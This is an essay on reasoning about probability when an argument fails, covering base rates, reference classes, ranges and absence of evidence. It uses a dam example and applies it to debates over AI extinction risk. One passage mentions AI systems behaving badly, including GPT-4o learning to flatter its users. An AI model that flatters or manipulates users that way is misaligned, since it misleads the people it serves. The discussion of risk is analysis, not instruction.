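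A market price is also hard to use as the fallback probability, because the bettors may have already heard the argument. Suppose they give it a 10 percent chance of being sound and think doom is certain if it is sound. A price of 13 percent then implies a fallback probability of about 3 percent, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.033 = 0.13. Zoellner saw this problem and added his extra bit on the generous assumption that no bettor had heard the argument.

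### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of cases, which statisticians call the reference class. If a record of such cases exists, it is the obvious place to look for the probability that applies if the argument fails.

Suppose the town consults a national register of 1,000 dams covering the past 20 years. The town leaves out any dam that failed the way the engineer described, because including those would count that kind of failure twice. Twenty dams failed in other ways, which gives the town its fallback probability of 0.02. But the town's dam is also concrete and more than sixty years old, so the town could have picked a different class of dams.

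| Reference class | Dams | Other failures | Fallback probability | The dam fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dams | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 11.8% |
| Concrete dams | 400 | 4 | 0.01 | 10.9% |
| Dams over sixty years old | 100 | 6 | 0.06 | 15.4% |
| Concrete dams over sixty years old | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

The choice of class matters most to the residents who most doubt the argument. The last column keeps the town's 0.10 for the engineer's route. A resident who accepts that figure gets a total between 10 and 15.4 percent, depending on which class he uses. A resident who thinks the engineer invented the whole story has only the fallback probability, which ranges from zero to 6 percent.

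The dams in a narrow class are more like this one, but there are fewer of them. Ten dams without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because even if the true failure rate were 6 percent, all ten would survive more than half the time (0.94^10 ≈ 0.54). A wide class has plenty of dams, but most are unlike this one. Engineers can narrow the choice of class because they know something about why dams fail. They can group dams by age, for example, and ignore the colour of the gatehouse.

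People arguing about a technology that nobody has built have less evidence. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander compares two reference classes for AI smarter than humans. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed humanity, which suggests a base rate of about 0 percent. But about a dozen times a species gave rise to a more intelligent successor, and by his account the successor wiped it out each time, which suggests about 100 percent. LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis". Alexander argues that a base rate is no easier to defend than any other estimate, because someone has to justify the choice of class.

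Neither record justifies a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1) / (n + 2) after it has happened s times in n similar trials. A hundred inventions without an extinction give 1/102, or about 1 percent, and twelve replacements out of twelve give 13/14, or about 93 percent. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, which the two sides dispute. Both classes are poor matches for the next case. Most inventions, such as spectacles and ploughs, could not have killed everyone however people used them, so they are hardly a test. Nobody knows that each early human species exterminated the one before it. Some may have evolved into the next, and none of them designed its successor.

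### An even split

Under the principle of indifference, a person gives equal probabilities to possibilities when she has no reason to favour any of them. Alexander applies it to a nonsense question, "are bloxors greeblic?", and answers 50 percent, because there are no grounds for thinking either yes or no more likely.

The trouble is that the result depends on how someone puts the question. A resident who claims to know nothing about the dam gives it a 0.5 chance of failing in the next ten years. If it survives, he will know nothing about the ten years after that either, and will say 0.5 again. His two answers imply a 0.75 chance of failure over twenty years, though he would have said 0.5 if someone had asked him about twenty years to begin with. (Splitting the outcomes into more categories moves the answer in a similar way.)

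People are also rarely that ignorant. Anyone who knows what a dam is knows that most dams are still standing. And a person who gave each of ten unconnected dangers an even chance of causing extinction would have to put humanity's chance of surviving all ten below one in a thousand. One person who replied to Zoellner objected that such an attitude would leave a person "neurotically obsessing over tons of things".

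Zoellner's reader chose 0.5 "for sheer lack of evidence either way", since no species has ever designed something smarter than itself. He also found the arguments on both sides equally bad, but that gives no extra support to 0.5, because arguments that cancel out leave a credence where it was before, whether that was 0.02 or 0.5.

### A low default for the unprecedented

Other people start with a very low probability whenever someone predicts a disaster of a kind that has never happened. They have good reason to, since people have predicted the end of the world many times and at most one such prediction can come true. Someone who believed every frightening prediction until somebody refuted it would nearly always be wrong.

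It is harder to say how low the default should be. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, which is some evidence that natural hazards such as asteroids rarely kill off a species like ours in any one century, though the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Our survival is hardly any evidence about a hazard that nobody could have created before last year. The hundred inventions, taken at face value, support a default of about one in a hundred, but not one in a million. The difference matters because someone who starts at one in a million needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250,000 to reach a credence of 0.2, while someone who starts at one in a hundred needs a ratio of about 25.

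Whether an event is unprecedented also depends on how it is described. No dam has ever failed at this spot on this river, so the collapse would be unprecedented in that sense, but dams have failed elsewhere. The first AI system to outsmart everybody can likewise be described as something new or as one more case of a powerful group displacing a weaker one. A person who applies the low default has already chosen to treat the event as new.

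### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, defended something close to a low default probability in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He writes that nearly all living Americans have always lived in relative safety and without radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring such change. Nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and he thinks nobody can predict the effects of AI any better. He therefore declines to answer the arguments for catastrophe on their own terms and recommends "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including extinction.

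Cowen also explains how intelligent people argue themselves into worrying. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and easier to describe. Someone who reasons about the future from scratch can picture a collapse more easily than she can picture how everything will work together, so she becomes more pessimistic the longer she reasons.

He expects critics to ask whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He thinks the stable world of the past few decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so people might as well benefit from the change. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and he would rather the United States led than China did. He wants to go ahead, but he also supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend)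 and has funded some of it.

Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. A person who commits it says that the situation is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it, and concludes that it will be fine. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring.

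Alexander then tries to find a version of Cowen's argument that works. Perhaps Cowen means that few things kill humanity, and that under so much uncertainty no argument can shift that low base rate. But nobody has a base rate for starships or superhuman AI, and the reference classes people propose give opposite answers. Perhaps he means that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. But then the estimated risk from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another thing its crew might want, such as uranium or converts. Or perhaps he means that a danger nobody has proved has a probability of zero, which Alexander rejects outright.

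*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to a pure case of the fallacy. It argues that forecasts that extend beyond the next decade and need several assumptions move from the knowable to the unknowable, and it proposes setting the existential risk aside to focus on nearer harms. It calls the unknowable kind "aleatory uncertainty", which usually means chance of the sort found in a throw of dice. But that sort of chance can be both exact and large, as in Russian roulette, where the player cannot know where the bullet is and has a one in six chance of dying.

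Cowen called Alexander's reply "a gross misrepresentation", in a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 6 agents of change*. He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that all this is happening anyway, as well as China, historical reasoning and Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability). In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander answered with a comparison to climate change. National security officials may care more about beating China than about burning less coal, which is a real obstacle to cutting emissions but does not make a hotter planet harmless.

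Cowen's complaint is fair, because his post ends by advising us to go ahead and never claims that all will be well. If the alternatives are dangerous too, that advice could be right even when the risk from AI is large. A town that must choose between a valley below a dam and a hillside prone to landslides may sensibly stay in the valley, though that doesn't make the dam any stronger. But Cowen also calls extinction from AI "a distant possibility", which is a claim about probability that the lack of a safe alternative doesn't support.

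The best support for it in Cowen's post is his point that destruction is easy to describe. If clever people would produce persuasive stories of AI catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous, those stories have a likelihood ratio near 1. This is a good undercutter, and none of Alexander's three readings includes it. But it leaves the reader with the fallback probability and cannot show that this probability is low, so Cowen needs another argument for that. He says that every specific scenario is unlikely, which is true of detailed scenarios, but "everyone dies" covers a great many of them. He also points out that fire and printing did more good than harm, but relying on that reference class means no longer being radically agnostic. Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which isn't a radically agnostic view either.

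Alexander is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety. But his starship example favors his argument, because everyone in the story can see the ship and knows that its builders can cross interstellar space, whereas much of the argument about AI is over whether anything so powerful is coming. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent, which he attributes to having thought about the question a lot. He also says that total uncertainty would mean 50 percent and that anyone with another number has to make a specific case. By that standard both men need to make a specific case, and neither does so in his post.

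### The burden of proof

In a podcast description that Cowen reposted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to restrict freedom over a risk that is "far from certain". Both remarks concern the burden of proof, a rule about who has to argue and who loses if the arguments are inconclusive. Debates and governments need such rules, but the rules do not determine how probable something is.

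Suppose the law lets the town drain the reservoir only if the engineer shows that the dam will probably fail. If the chance of failure is 11.8 percent, she loses and the reservoir stays full. Under a different law, the reservoir is drained unless the owner shows that the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. He would lose and the reservoir would be drained, even though the dam is no more dangerous than it was under the first law.

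A rule of this kind usually reflects what the possible mistakes would cost. If draining the reservoir costs 5 million and removes the danger, and the town values what it would lose in a failure at 200 million, draining is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure is above 5/200, or 0.025. The decision can then depend entirely on the fallback probability. Someone who dismisses the engineer completely should leave the water in if he uses the 0.02 for all dams, and drain it if he uses the 0.06 for old ones.

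Alexander gives an example of people mistaking the rule for a probability. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, he writes, doctors found no study of whether the virus could spread between humans and announced that there was no evidence it could. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, but they treated "it can't" as the position that needed no evidence. He contrasts this with an untested drug that someone hopes will cure cancer. Doubting that the drug works is reasonable because most things do not cure cancer. This base rate would be just as good a reason for doubt if the drug's critics had to make their case first.

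Zoellner asked his readers for arguments that were simple, and either self-evident or backed by evidence. One reader replied by demanding a good argument for survival. The demand was fair, and it shows why such disputes remain unresolved. Each side can wait indefinitely for the other's argument while both rely on some probability of catastrophe.

### Using a range

Someone with no good fallback probability can decline to choose one. Philosophers and statisticians who favour imprecise probabilities represent that person's opinion by a set of probabilities, often a range, instead of a single number. If the town cannot decide among the three larger classes in its register, its fallback probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.06. With the probability of the engineer's route at 0.10, the chance that the dam fails is between 10.9 and 15.4 percent.

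Giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number can show how much evidence supports an estimate. A person may give a probability of 0.5 both to heads on a coin she has tossed a thousand times and to the claim that bloxors are greeble, about which she has no evidence. Cowen used Knightian uncertainty to make roughly this distinction. It does little to support his conclusion, because a wide range includes high probabilities as well as low ones. Someone who cannot put a number on the risk of extinction from AI is no more justified in calling it "distant" than in putting it at 33 percent.

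A range can also make a decision harder. Draining is worthwhile above 2.5 percent, and the town's whole range is above that, so the town can decide without knowing where in the range the truth lies. But a resident who dismisses the engineer has a range from 1 to 6 percent, so draining is wasteful at the bottom of his range and worthwhile at the top. He needs another rule to decide. He could act on the highest figure, but then anyone could frighten him by raising the upper end of the range.

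He may even turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose a bookmaker offers him a ticket that pays 100 if the dam fails. The price is 3, and he values the ticket at anything from 1 to 6. She then offers him a ticket that pays 100 if the dam stands. The price is 96, and he values this one at anything from 94 to 99. He has no clear reason to buy either ticket, but together they cost 99 and are certain to pay 100. Defenders of ranges reply, correctly, that he would buy both if he saw them together, but he may be offered them separately.

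The other difficulty is that evidence may not narrow the range. If a person's range runs from 0.02 to 0.5 and she receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, her range becomes about 0.04 to 0.67, which is wider than before. If it started at 0 to 1, no ordinary evidence would narrow it. A useful range therefore has to leave some probabilities out, and she has to defend its two ends much as she would defend a single number.

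### Signs of an unstated fallback

People often use a fallback probability without mentioning it. The most common sign is that they go straight from criticizing an argument to a conclusion about the risk. For example, a resident lists everything wrong with the engineer's argument and then concludes that the dam is safe. He has used a fallback probability close to zero, which he can't have gotten from the flaws in her argument.

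Vague words can also hide the probability a person has in mind. *Tyler Cowen*, a post on Stanford's Book Haven blog, quotes Cowen as having "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", which leaves his credence open. Alexander makes the same complaint about "distant possibility", and asks whether it means 33 percent, 5 to 10 percent or 1 percent. Such a phrase can suggest a risk high enough to sound open-minded and low enough to ignore, even though there may be no probability that is both.

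Choosing an analogy may also mean choosing a fallback. Comparing AI to the printing press suggests a low probability of catastrophe because humanity survived every case in that class, while comparing it to a more intelligent species suggests a high one because the weaker side did badly in those cases. A high fallback is as easy to miss as a low one. Someone who asks "What would look different today if the dam were going to stand?" is treating failure as the default, even though the question sounds like a neutral request for evidence.

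Sometimes a person states the probability that applies if the argument fails, but asks others not to dispute it. Zoellner gave his as 13 percent, then asked readers not to argue that he was using the wrong base rate. One reader replied that the base rate was the main difference between them.

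## When an unconvincing argument counts against its conclusion

An unconvincing argument usually leaves a reader's estimate of its conclusion's probability unchanged. Sometimes the reader should lower that estimate, and in 2026 two people argued about when. They were discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed it and put the chance that a misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. He found this alarming, but he didn't think the book justified Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

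Max Harms published a long reply. He is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In much of the reply, he criticizes the way the reviewer multiplied five stages together. He also wrote that inconclusive evidence for an idea is "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves", which started a separate argument. A commenter answered that it sounded like a problem with the idea.

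Harms gave the example of someone who makes a wild claim before the invention of the telescope and defends it with a convoluted philosophical argument. The listener thinks the claim is 1 percent likely before hearing the argument and about 1 percent likely afterwards. If asked why he doesn't believe it, he should say that his prior is low. He may list the argument as a reason for the claim, or leave it out as too weak to mention, but he shouldn't list "lack of proof" as a reason against it.

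The commenter thought a book was different because a leading expert would put the best arguments in it, so someone who had read it and found nothing convincing would know more than someone who had never looked. Harms agreed that weak evidence counts against a hypothesis that predicts strong evidence. If the thesis were that AI will *obviously* kill everyone, the lack of a consensus would be a good reason to disbelieve it. But he didn't think the book's actual thesis predicted a consensus. He asked how the commenter would express the update in probabilities, and the commenter asked about the book's title instead.

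### The missing calculation

Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior of 10 percent, looks for a convincing case and finds none. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this result was if the claim is true with how probable it was if the claim is false. The last column of the table shows what his credence would have been if he had found a convincing case.

| Missing if true | Missing if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence if missing | Credence if found |
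|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 6.9% | 30.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 2.4% | 47.1% |

Harms's example from before the telescope belongs in the top row, because nobody could have had good evidence about the claim either way. The commenter had something like the bottom row in mind. Harms and the commenter agreed about the principle but disagreed about which entry in the first column applied.

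The second column is below 1 because clever people sometimes make a convincing case for something false. Cowen thinks that stories of destruction are easy to tell whether or not they are true, and a reader who agrees with him should use a lower figure than 0.9. If the reader lowers it to 0.6 in the middle row, the ratio becomes 1, and the lack of a convincing case should not change his estimate of the risk. A critic therefore can't give full weight to both complaints, that persuasive stories of doom are easy to produce and that this author failed to produce one.

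Readers can also mistakenly count the same weakness twice. An argument that raises their estimate of a claim's probability from 10 percent to 40 hasn't convinced them that the claim is true, but it is evidence for it. The 40 percent already accounts for the argument's failure to prove the claim, so they would be wrong to lower it afterwards for that reason.

### Sober on absence of evidence

Whenever finding something would support a claim, looking for it and not finding it counts against the claim. This follows from the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, a 2009 paper by the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, uses this law to examine the common saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Under any hypothesis, the probabilities of seeing something and of not seeing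 it add up to 1. So if seeing it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, not seeing it must be less probable when the claim is true.

The two effects can differ greatly in size, though. Sober's main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species, which is evidence that they share an ancestor. Suppose, for illustration, that people would find such a fossil with probability 1 in 100 if the species share an ancestor and 1 in 10,000 if they don't. Finding one multiplies the odds of a shared ancestor by 100. Not finding one multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.9999, or about 0.99, which barely changes them. A missing fossil is such weak evidence against a shared ancestor because few animals leave fossils and people dig up few of those.

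Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of someone who fishes a lake with a net and catches only fish longer than ten inches. If the net's holes let every smaller fish through, the catch would have looked the same whether or not the lake was full of small fish. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the slogan is right in this case.

### How hard anyone looked

An argument from ignorance infers that something is so because nobody has shown otherwise. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, point out that some of these arguments are good, although textbooks have often treated the form as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't". In one good argument, a passenger who doesn't see Oxford in the timetable for the Cardiff to London train concludes that the train won't stop there. The conclusion is safe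 because a timetable lists every stop.

This kind of completeness, which the literature calls epistemic closure, comes in degrees. Someone who has checked only the drawer and the washing machine for a red sock can be fairly certain that it is lost, and after searching the whole house they can be almost certain. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation*, built this into a theory of how strong such arguments are. In this theory, a search may turn up evidence for a claim, evidence against it, or nothing, whereas a textbook treatment might allow only two results. The strength of the inference from "nothing" depends on how probable that result is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false.

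Hahn and Oaksford also ran experiments to test whether the factors in their theory affect how people rate arguments from ignorance, circular arguments, and slippery slope arguments. They took the results as support for extending Bayesian accounts of reasoning to everyday argument. If people find the timetable argument more convincing than the ghost argument, they are making a reasonable inference, and the textbooks were wrong to condemn all arguments from ignorance.

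Suppose the town below the dam has a credence of 0.5 that there is seepage, and hires a driller to look for it. Each borehole has an independent 0.3 chance of finding seepage if there is any, and never finds seepage that isn't there.

| Dry boreholes | Likelihood ratio | Seepage | The dam fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.5% |

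A resident could say "there is no evidence of seepage from drilling" in any of the four rows. In the top row, this would mean only that nobody has drilled. In the bottom row, it would mean that the engineer's route is nearly ruled out, leaving mostly the fallback probability.

Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about AI because they have spent many years looking for solutions and found none. Someone might have started with a credence of 0.5 that present-day researchers can find a solution, and thought that these three had a 0.3 chance of finding it by now if so. Their failure should lower his credence to 0.41, the same as one dry borehole. If he thinks they have searched nearly everywhere, it should fall much lower. A critic who says that a small group has looked in only a few places is disputing the 0.3, and has a good argument if he can name a place where nobody has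 looked.

### Whether the danger would show early

If a dam's foundation is washing away, wet ground or muddy water usually appears below the dam, so years without either are some evidence that the foundation isn't washing away. Years without a warning sign are very little evidence that a fault in the rock won't slip, because a fault may do nothing for centuries beforehand.

Harms and the reviewer, Bentham's Bulldog, disagree largely about which kind of danger AI poses. The reviewer wrote that AI models so far had been nice and friendly, which he took as a sign that training works. Harms thinks they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. On his view, a dangerous technology and a safe one would look alike at this stage, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. The reviewer partly conceded this in conversation with Harms, saying that the systems weren't so much nice as not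 agentic, meaning they did not pursue goals of their own.

Harms also disputes the observation. He names three systems that behaved badly: Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot; GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that learned to flatter its users; and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. He adds that he would not believe such systems were aligned even if everything had seemed fine. But by Sober's symmetry, if bad behaviour raises the probability of danger, good behaviour would have lowered it, though perhaps only slightly. Harms can treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence only if bad behaviour at this stage would have been uncommon even on the way to a catastrophe. For example, if bad behaviour has a probability of 0.1 when the danger is real and 0.01 when it isn't, seeing it multiplies the odds of danger by 10, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.91. If Harms thinks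 the danger made bad behaviour very likely, he should admit that good behaviour would have counted seriously against his view.

In the comments, he accepts a case of this kind. If an argument for doom predicted that every AI the size of Claude, Anthropic's model, would be obviously sociopathic, he thinks it is fair to count the failure of that prediction against the argument.

A believer can protect a claim from missing evidence by saying that the danger will give no sign until it is too late. He may be right, but he still can't keep all of his original credence. Suppose he began with 10 percent credence in the danger, split equally between a kind that would have shown signs by now with probability 0.9 and a kind that never shows any. A safe world would show no signs either. If none have appeared, the weight on the first kind falls to a tenth of what it was and the weight on the second stays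 the same. His total credence is now 0.055 / 0.955, or 5.8 percent, nearly all of it in the silent danger. More years without signs will hardly lower it further, which is reasonable as long as he gave the silent danger its 5 percent before he knew whether signs would appear.

### What the advocate would have shown

Most people don't search for evidence themselves. They hear it from someone who chose it, often to persuade them. A weak argument from such a person can be worse for the conclusion than silence because it suggests that the person had nothing better.

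Harris and colleagues tested this with 95 students at Cardiff University. Each student read an application from an invented pupil, James Driver, to study mathematics at Newcastle University, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read a reference and rated him again. In one group, the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his last two years at school wrote that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". A second group read the same sentence from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group read strong praise from the mathematics teacher for James's ability, followed by the sentence about punctuality.

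The teacher's faint praise lowered the ratings, but the same praise from the tutor had no reliable effect. In the third group, strong praise took the average rating to 77.5, and hearing that James was punctual then raised it further. Students who had marked him down said, for example, that the teacher had left out a lot about his ability. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, call this an inference from "critical missing evidence".

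This inference is sound. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that James is good at mathematics, and that James's teacher would have a 10 percent chance of keeping quiet about the subject if he is good and an 80 percent chance if he isn't. The teacher's silence should lower the student's estimate from 60 percent to 16 percent. A tutor who knows nothing about James's mathematics might have a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet if he is good and a 95 percent chance if he isn't, so the tutor's silence would lower the estimate only to 59 percent.

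The data fit this account well but not perfectly. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The students also estimated how likely each referee was to keep quiet. Of the 62 who read only faint praise and gave estimates, 58 thought silence more likely if James was bad at mathematics. Many of these had read the tutor's reference, so by their own estimates they should have marked James down at least a little, but as a group they didn't reliably do so.

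In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins used a game in which the strength of the evidence can be measured exactly. A judge must decide whether the average length of five sticks he cannot see, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. One contestant gets a reward if he decides it is above, and the other if he decides it is below. Each contestant may show him one stick. Before playing the judge, participants looked at an example set and picked the stick they thought each contestant would show first.

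If every whole-number length is equally likely, the chance that the average is above 5 is 47 percent before the judge sees a stick. Seeing a 6-inch stick picked at random raises that chance to 54 percent. But if the contestant who wants a high average picks his longest stick and it measures 6 inches, the other four can't be any longer. The chance then falls to about 3 percent, so the same stick is evidence against a high average.

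Of the 723 participants who finished the task, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak stick, their belief in that contestant's side averaged 34.7 out of 100, where 50 was neutral. The 238 who expected a weaker stick averaged 50.1. The first group's inference was reasonable. If whole-number lengths were equally likely, it was also cautious, because full confidence in their own assumption would have put their belief close to zero. The second group's answer was reasonable too if they thought a contestant might hold back his best stick. Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to these expectations, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made.

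Barnett and colleagues describe an explanation of why weak supporting evidence can backfire, from a 2002 study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen of how beliefs change during a jury trial. On this account, jurors expect a case to reach a minimum strength and treat supporting evidence that falls short as evidence for the other side. The first case they hear can set the standard for the second. Whether this is an error depends on where the standard comes from. If a prosecutor with a large staff calls only one witness, who saw very little, jurors can reasonably infer that there was nobody better to call. But an innocent man who spent the evening at home alone has only a weak alibi, however strong the case against him is. A juror who holds this against him because the prosecutor's case was stronger makes a mistake, because the man would have had little to offer whether or not he was guilty.

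Barnett and colleagues compared the minimum-strength explanation with their own on the data from the stick game. Their explanation fitted better, scoring −16.4 against −13.3 on a measure where lower is better, but each score had a standard error of more than 9, so this is weak support. The difference between 34.7 and 50.1 is better evidence that people's expectations about the speaker matter.

The inference applies equally to arguments that a danger is small. Suppose the owner of the dam tells a public meeting that it is safe because he had the gates painted last year. He has access to every inspection, and he would surely read out a clean report if he had one. If owners have such a report with probability 0.8 when their dam will stand and 0.2 when it will fail, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favour of failure. A resident who started with the town's estimate of 11.8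 percent should raise it to about 35 percent.

The commenter assumed that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contained their best arguments. Harms calls it a "101-level book" that they deliberately kept short for the general public, and he thinks that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as they are is probably making an error. A short popular book may leave out a technical argument that would persuade a specialist, so it belongs nearer the top of the first table than the bottom. A specialist who has also read the technical work and found no convincing argument there has searched more thoroughly, and should lower his credence further than a reader who was unconvinced by the book alone.

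A reader may also know the argument only from its opponents. Steven Sloman, a psychologist at Brown University, suggested in a university report on his research (Brown University, 2011) that a good way to undermine a position is to emphasise its weakest argument. Someone who learns the case for a catastrophe from a hostile critic would see a weak argument whether or not a strong one existed, so seeing a weak one is no reason to think the catastrophe less likely.

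### When weak evidence lowers belief by mistake

Sloman's own experiments, with Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow, concern a drop in belief that is much harder to defend. About a month before the 2010 American midterm elections, they asked 98 people how likely the Republicans were to win control of the House of Representatives. Everyone read that the elections were coming, and some also read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race there. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) gives the wording. Each person then chose between 10 dollars for certain and 30 dollars if the Republicans won the House.

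For anyone who cares only about the average payoff, the bet is worth taking when the chance of a Republican win is above one in three. The people who had read about Frazier were less likely to take it. One endorsement is almost no evidence about who will win the House, but it is hardly a reason to think the Republicans will lose.

The other experiments used similar pairs of questions. In one, people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read about a Senate bill that would give buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates, even though a separate group rated the bill as evidence for the outcome. In another, people were less willing to bet that milk would spoil by a certain date if they had read that the fridge had lost power for thirty minutes.

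Fernbach and his co-workers think people focus on the cause in front of them and forget the others. Someone who reads only about the election thinks of his own reasons the Republicans might win, such as a weak economy. But a reader who is told about Frazier asks whether an endorsement in Colorado could win them the House, and sees that it couldn't. He has left out the equivalent of the dam's fallback probability. So an engineer who mentions a real but minor problem with a dangerous dam could make the town below feel safer.

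People forget other causes even when they have a diagram showing them. The experiments in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* taught participants about invented categories, such as a type of star in which high density causes a large number of planets. In one version, density produced the planets 40 percent of the time. Other, unnamed causes produced such effects 25 percent of the time for some features and 75 percent for others. Given the named cause, the effect should have a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55 with the weak alternatives and 1 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.85 with the strong ones. Participants ignored relevant causes in all three experiments. Their answers were close to correct only when the researchers told them whether each alternative was present or absent. Listing the other routes to a disaster before judging the one he has heard about may help a doubter in the same way.

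Some commenters on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the study, thought Fernbach's participants were being sensible. They argued that a speaker normally gives his best evidence, so weak evidence suggests that there is nothing stronger. One added that a tiny tax credit shows how little Congress was willing to do for electric cars. That is a fair point, and it makes the car question a poor test. But the drop in belief about the milk and the election was an error. The commenters' argument doesn't apply to the milk, since nobody was trying to persuade anyone that it would spoil, and half an hour without power can't make milk keep longer. According to the study's abstract, the second of its five experiments also ruled out the explanation that weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence.

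People can also mistakenly lower their belief when a weak argument follows a strong one. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes how people who already have very strong evidence for something become less confident when they receive some weak evidence for it as well, which psychologists call the dilution effect. They seem to average the two when they should add them. The students who read about James did not make this mistake, and his punctuality still counted in his favour after the teacher's strong praise. A reader who meets a poor third argument for a catastrophe after two good ones should likewise keep the credence that the first two gave him. But if the third is so bad that it makes him doubt the author's judgement, he should check whether he accepted anything in the first two on trust.

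## How much another person's disbelief is worth

Sometimes a listener hears only an opinion, with no argument. Suppose a resident gives a smaller dam upstream a 10 percent chance of failing, and a neighbour tells her, "I think that's unlikely." His remark is evidence that the dam will stand if he is more likely to make it when the dam will stand than when it will fail. Say he would make it with probability 0.8 if the dam will stand and 0.4 if it will fail. The likelihood ratio is then 2 against failure, so her odds of failure drop from 1:9 to 1:18, and her credence in failure drops to 5.3 percent.

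The two figures can differ only if something connects his opinion to the state of the dam. He may have worked on it, or he may walk along the foot of it every morning. A man who has never seen the dam, and who says that dams, banks and the weather will all be fine, would have said the same whatever state it was in. His ratio is 1, so her credence should stay where it was. He may also agree with her, since an event with a ten percent chance is unlikely.

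Alarm should be judged the same way. If the neighbour always either doubts or worries aloud, he worries with probability 0.6 when the dam will fail and 0.2 when it will stand, a ratio of 3 in favour of failure. Hearing him worry would raise her estimate of the chance of failure from 10 percent to 25 percent.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), his colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. Giving up a job suggests that Coxon meant what he said. But people outside the companies hear about the researcher who resigns and not about the ones who stay. Suppose a thousand researchers each have a 1 percent chance of resigning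 with a warning if the danger is real and a 0.5 percent chance if it isn't. At least one such resignation is then more than 99 percent likely either way, so learning that someone resigned is almost no evidence about the danger. The number of resignations would be much better evidence, since we would expect about ten if the danger is real and about five if it isn't.

A set of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research has the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say, and that Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative. Among the interviewees, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google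 DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more.

### Five doubters

If five neighbours doubt that the upstream dam will fail, the resident can multiply their likelihood ratios only if their opinions are independent, given whether the dam will fail. That is, if she knew whether it would fail, learning one neighbour's opinion wouldn't help her predict another's. Five independent doubters with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32. Her odds that the dam will fail become 1 to 288, a credence of about 0.35 percent.

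Now suppose all five neighbours read the same consultant's report and repeat its verdict. The report has a ratio of 2. Once she has taken it into account, the neighbours' opinions add no further evidence, so she should stop at 5.3 percent.

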